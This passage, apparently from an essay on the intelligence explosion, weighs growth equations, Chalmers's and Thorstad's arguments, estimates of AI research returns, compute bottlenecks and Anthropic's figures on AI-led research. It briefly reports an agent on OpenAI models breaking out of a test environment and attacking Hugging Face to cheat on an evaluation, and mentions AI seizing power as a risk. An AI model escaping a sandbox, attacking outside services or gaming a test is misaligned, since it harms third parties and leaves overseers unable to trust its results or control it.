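The model makes another simplification that may matter more, which is to treat any improvement in software as equivalent to some number of extra copies of the AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It measures efficiency and capability separately, because a more capable AI can do things that no number of weaker copies could. The objection can count for or against an explosion. If the new software only takes less compute to run, a thousandfold improvement may bring little progress, but if it is more capable, one doubling might bring more progress than the equation predicts.

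### Why nothing becomes infinite

When progress speeds up, the equation implies that infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so all of them together take about 3.4 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the whole series takes less than 21 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Its percentage rate rises with the quantity itself, instead of staying constant as in exponential growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) traces the idea in AI to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff and describes it as the basis of many scenarios of rapid take-off.

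David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years of work, and the AIs doing the work run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, three months and so on, which adds up to four years. This is the same equation with λ = 1 and β = 0, which means ideas never get harder to find.

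Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, since a finite supply of energy would stop it. Software also has limits. For example, no program will ever make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist. Practical delays would matter long before those limits. By the twentieth doubling in the example, the company would have six hours to think of an improvement, test it and train a new model.

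The equation can therefore describe the early part of an explosion but be badly wrong about the later part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a case in which λ exceeds β by 0.39 and the first doubling takes four and a half months. The growth rate rises more than tenfold in about 17 months, which is dramatic but possible to imagine, and less than two months after that the formula gives an infinite growth rate.

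Davidson and Houlden deal with this by setting a ceiling on software and lowering r by a fixed amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 2 and the ceiling is 20 doublings away. Progress speeds up for the first ten doublings, until r falls to 1, and slows down after that. The result is an S-shaped curve with a steep middle, and the explosion could still be enormous. They admit that the distance to the ceiling is largely guesswork, and that r may fall in some other way. *From AGI to ASI* also treats the point where such frictions set in as unknown.

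### Chalmers's argument

The equation describes how fast an explosion would go if machines could do the research. Chalmers asked whether superintelligence would follow at all, and set out Good's reasoning so that an opponent has to choose which step to reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

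1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He measures intelligence by what a system does, so the argument doesn't require the machines to be conscious.

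He defends the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce what it does. He also points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

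Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain is not extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible because people can improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer.

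The amplification premise is Good's own idea, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the sequence eventually passes any level of intelligence. If the gains instead halve at each step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

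Chalmers defended this thesis, though he thought it was the most promising place to attack the argument. He wrote that small differences in ability among humans seem to make large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while most people design nothing important. This example is weaker than it looks because it compares two designers facing the same problem, whereas each machine in the sequence has to improve on a better machine than its predecessor did.

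The proportionality thesis is also about the size of each step and leaves open how long the step takes. When λ is smaller than β, the software in the equation still keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The thousandfold improvement that took 15 years would still count as "soon after", because Chalmers uses the phrase to mean within decades. A person can therefore accept his conclusion and reject the sudden explosion that many people associate with it.

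Chalmers also considered the objection that intelligence is not a single measurable thing. He replied that the argument needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between it and the abilities people care about. That link could fail if, for example, machines became extraordinary programmers without getting much better at making peace. An intelligence explosion would then still happen, but it would not help with war.

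He thought defeaters were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. These include circumstances such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, but he considered defeaters based on motives more likely. People may decide not to build AI+ or may prevent others from building it, and AI+ systems may see no advantage in creating their own successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent the development of AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

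### What people would see

A software-only explosion could happen inside existing data centres, and people outside the company might at first notice only that new models were improving unusually fast. One that also needed better chips or more factories would be slower and harder to miss. *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates how far each could go in effective compute, the amount of computing power needed to get the same results without the better software. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought a jump about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

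| What AI improves | Longest delay in the loop | Room for growth in effective compute | Where power would lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 10^12 times | The owners of existing chips and algorithms, probably in the United States |
| Software and chip design | Many months, to produce enough of the new chips | About 10^18 times | The same owners, plus chip-making countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
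| Software, chip design and chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 10^23 times, using energy captured on Earth | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

These figures are very rough, but the order of events makes sense. AI companies can automate their own software work first because they have all the data they need about it. Automating chip-making and factory construction would come later, because much of the knowledge in chip-making passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and building factories requires capable robots.

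The loops could combine in several ways. In a gradual scenario, better software and chip designs are not enough to accelerate progress, which starts at about its early-2020s pace and becomes extremely fast only after robots have built many new factories. In a bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until the factories catch up. In a rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build factories much sooner. AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays in the gradual and bumpy scenarios, so it may come too late for people hoping it will rescue them by a certain date.

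Philosophers once discussed a take-off lasting hours or days. *Three types of intelligence explosion* calls this very unlikely because computing power is limited and models take time to train. Davidson and Houlden think that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as in recent years and might be more than ten times as fast, but that 30 times would need a fundamentally new approach. At three times the recent pace, one year would bring about as much progress as the three years between GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject, and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden estimate that six years' worth of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers as good as the top human experts into 30 million that are far better and think four times as fast.

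Whether one project would dominate depends partly on the type of explosion and partly on how sharply it accelerates, because acceleration can turn a short lead into a commanding one. Suppose two companies go through the same explosion with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, but one starts six months after the other. When the leader's software is a thousand times better than at the start, the follower's is only about ten times better. Under steady growth, the leader would never be more than one doubling ahead. The calculation assumes that the follower cannot buy, copy or steal the leader's discoveries, which is a large assumption because researchers in the industry often change employers.

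When each AI model is only a little better than the last, people can discover the technology's harmful effects while it is still fairly weak. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that rapid progress, with larger jumps between releases, would remove this chance, and that AI's abilities could outpace both safety research and society's capacity to respond.

### A century in a decade

To illustrate this pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten. In that decade, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

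If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people cannot think, argue or learn ten times as fast, and institutions keep to their own timetables. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a US advisory committee met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining a century of change at the normal pace, with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

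Their case for such a decade applies the ideas equation to technology as a whole, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21-fold, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. It must then grow by 40% a year, because new ideas would become harder to find ten times as quickly as they do now. The total increase over ten years is roughly 600-fold. The number of human researchers grows by only about 4% a year, which is too slow to supply this increase, but AI research effort might. They raise the requirement tenfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than particle physics or drug development.

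This scenario doesn't depend on a self-accelerating software loop. A large enough workforce of machine researchers could produce a century of technology in a decade even if λ were smaller than β for AI software, as long as investment in chips kept the workforce growing. They also expect what they call an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that make more robots. They think industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months.

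MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring cures and material abundance, along with "grand challenges". AI systems might seize power, or a small group of people might use AI to do so. More people could gain access to new weapons. Governments would have to decide, perhaps within months, what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space.

They accept that a superintelligence with the right goals could help with many of these problems. But some of the problems would arise before it existed, and some solutions would work only if people agreed on them beforehand. For instance, countries are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows which will end up with the most. So even an intelligence explosion that produced a helpful superintelligence would create new emergencies, and people would have to deal with some of them on their own.

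### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes a much calmer event. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and expected robots that build other robots to add to it. But he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He predicted that people would be amazed by each new ability, then get used to it and want the next. He also expected whole kinds of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would be getting richer so quickly that it could afford new ways to help.

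Altman compared progress to "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true of exponential growth, the case in which λ equals β. If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling comes sooner than the last and the view ahead gets steeper. Altman also raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a month, 120 times the normal pace. Even smooth progress can be far too fast for parliaments and courts to keep up with.

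Altman is confident that people will cope because they have adapted before, for example to the change in jobs after the industrial revolution. But that change took generations, and MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people would have only a few years. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for setting out his views but accused him of trying to persuade readers that all will be well when by default it won't be.

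By July 2026, Altman was saying that the singularity had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that because Altman sees the singularity as gradual, each new ability could count as another sign that the transformation has begun. That makes his claim hard to test. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense is easier to test, because machines would have to be making the improvements, and improvements of the same size would have to come faster and faster.

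## Whether an intelligence explosion is likely

Premise 3 is that an intelligence explosion can happen in time to prevent decline. Under the feedback equation, progress could speed up, hold steady or slow down once machines do AI research, so the premise depends on numbers that researchers have only recently begun to measure. The fullest philosophical case against it, David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), predates most of those measurements. Thorstad argued that an explosion requires implausible growth and that its best-known defenders gave little reason to expect it. His paper came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there are now four years of rapid progress to check it against.

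### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level, so impressive AI doesn't refute him. He denies that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. Many things accelerate for a while and then level off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

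He first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This was a fair demand when the case for an explosion consisted mostly of thought experiments. Economists can now estimate the return on AI research, and most of their estimates are close to the threshold, so the objection is weaker against the claim that progress would *begin* to accelerate. It is still as strong against the claim that acceleration would last through a millionfold improvement, for which there is no direct evidence.

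Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Machine researchers would face the same problem, since the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

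His main example is computer chips, where maintaining the same pace of progress between 1971 and 2014 took 18 times as many researchers. But this example doesn't support his conclusion. The number of researchers doubled about four times in that period, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of researchers produced roughly five doublings of transistors. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, r was about 5, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If chips could have done all the research on chips, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. AI software may well have a lower return than chips, but falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

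Thorstad's point about bottlenecks has held up better. If a program has ten steps that take equally long, and nine become instantaneous, the program runs only ten times as fast. AI research still needs chips for experiments and months for training, and much of the recent dispute is about how far these needs will limit it.

He also expected physical limits to slow progress. The smallest transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. So far AI companies have got round these limits by buying more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the total supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. That growth can't continue indefinitely, because it takes money and electricity. A software explosion would have to happen without it. Progress over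 the past decade relied heavily on that growth, so it is poor evidence that software could accelerate alone.

His last doubt is about how much intelligence improves with better hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

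The pattern is real and has continued. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, rise by a roughly constant amount each time computing power multiplies by a given factor. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning.

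Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially. The evaluation group METR now has one, the "time horizon", which estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023. At the faster rate it grows about sevenfold a year. Effective compute grew faster, perhaps 13-fold a year, so the horizon's growth is sublinear in Thorstad's sense, though still rapid. The horizon also measures success on software and research tasks, a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

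### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers used Alan Turing as an example to support the claim that more intelligence brings at least proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, can't show that this relationship would hold through many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed his machines. Chalmers inferred greater design ability from greater intelligence, but the two are different.

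In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calculates how fast an AI improves by dividing the design effort going into it by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. He gets intelligence to reach infinity in 18 months by assuming that recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent. He supports this assumption with Moore's law, saying that roughly constant effort doubled capacity every 18 months. But the effort was not constant, since the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold. Thorstad is right that this undermines Bostrom's inference.

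Thorstad was less convincing on Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might improve quickly by reading a great deal. He replied that humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, and that "this knowledge has only taken us so far." Since then, training on enormous quantities of text has produced the most capable AI systems ever built. It took machines much further than he implied, although it did not produce the sudden superintelligence he was arguing against.

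These criticisms show that two arguments fail, but an explosion could still happen for other reasons. Thorstad also concedes that harder ideas may not seriously obstruct research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. That matters for premise 3 because a rescue might require machines much better than people at research, but perhaps not machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

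### How much does AI research return?

More recently, researchers have tried to settle the matter by measuring r. They usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If algorithms need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same result, and research effort triples each year, then r is 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects several such estimates, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues based on computer chess and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds its own.

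| Data behind the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Recent AI models, mainly the cost of running them (*Efficiency vs Capability*) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

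Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, and all but one of the ranges include values above and below it. Davidson and Houlden use their estimate to forecast what would happen once AI had taken over all AI research. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Both figures depend on their guess about how far software is from its ceiling.

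*Efficiency vs Capability* assumes that some research tasks will always need people. Under that assumption, an explosion requires two conditions. AI must become cheaper to run fast enough to keep increasing the supply of machine researchers, and it must learn new tasks fast enough that the shrinking share left to people doesn't limit overall progress. If either condition fails, growth eventually slows down.

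The second condition looks easier to meet. The paper uses METR's tasks and the time people took to complete them to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, above the threshold of 1. The result for the first condition is very close to the threshold. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives the 1.07 in the table.

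To see how much the uncertainty in its inputs matters, the paper draws them at random 200,000 times from the ranges in published work. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. According to the paper, this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are too rough and are based on past data. The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could measure this rate far better than outsiders can.

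Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That is about 60% of what is needed, though they think the feedback has been getting stronger.

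That estimate relies heavily on what people say about their own productivity. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging how much it helps.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If each 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, the total comes to 2.5%. With feedback this strong, the same growth in chips and staff would eventually produce progress about two and a half times as fast as it would without feedback. This would not be an explosion, because progress would slow down again once companies stopped adding chips and staff.

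### Would scarce chips stop it?

*Efficiency vs Capability* leaves out a possible shortage of chips for experiments, which could hold back a software explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest reasons to doubt that one will happen.

The likelihood of an intelligence explosion depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, a laboratory with millions of machine researchers and few chips can make up for the shortage by choosing its experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, however many machine researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, but in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused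 one without AI.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. For example, if bakers' wages rise while ovens get cheaper, a bakery that can replace bakers with ovens will buy many more ovens per baker, while one that needs a baker for every oven will keep the same ratio.

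In their first version, they measured research computing power directly. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose 2.58%. On this estimate, computing power and researchers are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

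In their second version, they counted experiments at close to the size of the company's best models. As those models grew, each experiment needed more computing power, so its cost rose faster than wages even though each unit of computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like bakers who each need an oven, and adding machine researchers without more chips would add nothing.

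Data from the same companies and years therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. The data can't show whether they do. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training computing. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with only about 10% of research and development computing going to final training runs. A different ratio would not change the estimates if it were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

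The first estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold for an explosion to be possible. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all their checks, but this change reverses the conclusion. Even a perfect estimate would come from years in which staff and chips grew together. An explosion would multiply the number of researchers by thousands while the number of chips stayed the same, which no company has tried.

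One reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that past efficiency improvements have let companies do more with the same chips, and that this could keep making experiments and training runs faster. Whitfill and Wu respond that if better algorithms also make the best model more powerful, an experiment close to its size still takes the same share of the company's chips. Their result also holds if researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of that size, as long as the fraction stays fixed. To get around this, machine researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the best model. Perhaps they could, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

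### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Some AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the estimate uses a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Anthropic describes AI as leading at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5.

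To calculate the figure, Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had taken over each one. *Efficiency vs Capability* points out that Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them. A company's own model is also not an ideal judge of its own contribution.

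Even if the figure is exactly right, it measures the share of the work Claude does, not how fast the work goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 35% faster. The rapid rise since February also partly reflects the scale, on which a task jumps to the next level when AI crosses a threshold. A modest improvement in Claude can therefore move many tasks at once.

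Claude's share of the code is much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the company's figure in June, and an October securities filing by Anthropic put the share of code contributions at over 90% in September. But code is an input to research, and more of it doesn't mean proportionately more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet in August the company did not believe AI had even doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

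Thorstad's point about bottlenecks would lead us to expect the gap between eight times the code and less than twice the speed. Something other than writing code now limits the research, possibly choosing what to try. Claude is improving at this too. In an experiment described by The Next Web, Anthropic looked at difficult moments in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

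These figures are good evidence that AI now contributes to its own improvement. They don't show that the improvement would accelerate on its own, because other inputs have been growing too. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have roughly doubled or tripled each year, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. A clear test would be to hold chips and staff constant and measure whether the time between improvements of the same size kept shrinking, but no company has a commercial reason to do that. The Decoder reports that Anthropic treats full recursive self-improvement, in which only computing power limits the pace, as one of several possible scenarios.

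### What forecasters expect

Older surveys of experts found little support for a sudden explosion but considerable support for a slow one. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions after matching a typical human in them. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Among highly cited AI researchers, who had less connection with the organisers, the figures were 5% and 50%.

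The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about a different milestone, when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's results were known. An intelligence explosion could begin much sooner, because it requires AI to master AI research, not every desk job.

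Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. Algorithms are unusually easy to improve by trial and error because a computer can check whether a new one is faster. They also expect growth spurts. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, even infinite progress on that one only halves the total cost.

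In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view. They regard AI as transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI changes the world.

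This is a serious possibility, and it fits Anthropic's figures on code and research speed. It would be less convincing if AI's judgment in open-ended work started to catch up, and the experiment on choosing the next step is a small sign that it might. On present evidence, some acceleration from AI research seems likely, since it is already happening. A self-sustaining software explosion is possible but no more than 50% likely, because r is so close to 1 and so little is known about the need for chips. An explosion that continued until machines were as far above us as we are above mice is less likely still.

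### Would it come in time?

If the threat is a shortage of researchers, even a slow explosion would probably arrive in time. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak around 2056, and the UN expects the peak in the 2080s. In Jones's model, the serious slowdown in technology comes decades after the peak. If the Forecasting Research Institute's date of around 2050 is right, and superintelligence takes the further 30 years that Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought might be needed, it would arrive around 2080, when the slowdown would have barely begun.

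The date of an intelligence explosion matters much more for nuclear war and engineered plagues than for falling birth rates, because those disasters could happen in any year. If the chance of a civilisation-ending disaster were 0.5% a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would add up to about 2% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. An explosion could come in time to remove most of that danger or too late to remove any of it, and nobody could know in advance which.

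The likelihood of an intelligence explosion is not direct evidence of whether humanity needs one, and needing one would not make it more likely. If a singularity were necessary to prevent decline but impossible, decline would be unavoidable, however much we wanted to avoid it.

But the evidence on likelihood does bear in another way on whether humanity needs a singularity. Machine researchers could make up for a shrinking population without superintelligence, whether r is 0.8 or 1.5. At 0.8 no self-sustaining explosion would follow, and at 1.5 the machine researchers would have to exist before the explosion could start.

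## From greater intelligence to solved problems

Premise 4 is that if an intelligence explosion does come in time, its products would solve the problems behind the decline. Greater intelligence obviously helps with a mathematical proof, but it is less obvious how much it helps with a clinical trial that has to last three years, or with a parliament that refuses to raise taxes.

### Returns to intelligence

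In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is how much more a business produces when it adds a little more of either. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested thinking about intelligence in the same way. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a project with plenty of intelligence may gain little from adding more if it is short of something else.

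Amodei had a particular kind of machine in mind, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each AI would be cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed. (He repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a later essay about the risks.) He didn't think these machines would transform the world within days, but he also rejected the view that they would add very little. He listed five things that could hold them back:

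- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- A lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but need a bigger accelerator to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
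- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments keep some working technologies out of use, such as supersonic flight, and an AI with good values would not simply override them.
- The laws of physics, which limit how fast anything can travel and how little energy a computation can use.

Only the last of these is absolute. Amodei expects intelligence to eventually find ways around many of the others, for example by designing the bigger accelerator or by replacing animal experiments with experiments on cells.

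His view counts against the claim that humanity needs a full intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he says that AI will probably keep improving itself well beyond this level, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because other factors will limit progress by then. If he is right, the country of geniuses would bring most of the benefit, and the explosion beyond it would add much less. The LessWrong writer disagrees and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. Nobody can be, but anyone counting on a rescue needs more than the possibility of a way around them, and the evidence varies greatly from one problem to another.

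### The bottleneck formula

The effect of a bottleneck is easy to calculate. Let f be the share of the work that intelligence speeds up, measured by the time it takes now, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The term 1 − f is the time spent on work that is not sped up, and f/s is the time the rest now takes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

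In an imaginary ten-year drug programme, researchers spend 40% of the time thinking, which includes designing molecules and interpreting results. They spend the other six years growing cells, treating patients and waiting to see how the patients respond. If the thinking goes twice as fast, the programme takes eight years, and if it goes ten times as fast, 6.4 years. Even infinite intelligence would only cut the programme to six years, making it 1.67 times as fast. A tenfold increase in thinking speed therefore saves 3.6 years, which is 90% of the most that faster thinking could save.

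*Academia x Industry* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programmers. In a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft developers, coding, testing and other tasks that AI can now help with took up about 44% of their time. Doing those tasks ten times as fast would make the developers only 1.66 times as productive.

The formula describes how long one project takes, but not how many projects can run at once. A country of geniuses could start thousands of drug programmes together. The first cures would still take six years, but many might then arrive in the same year. This would greatly help people with cancer or heart disease, for whom the number of treatments matters most, but it would help much less against an engineered plague, which could do its damage in months.

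It also assumes that the plan stays the same. A cleverer researcher might find that some of the six years were unnecessary. If she cut them to two, and the thinking took no time, the programme would go five times as fast. She might also choose better drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would double the number of medicines from the same trials.

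### Disease: more ideas than anyone can test

Amodei is most optimistic about biology. He predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten, preventing or curing nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers. He bases this on a guess that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are often tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and he thinks more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

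He points out that a small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general.

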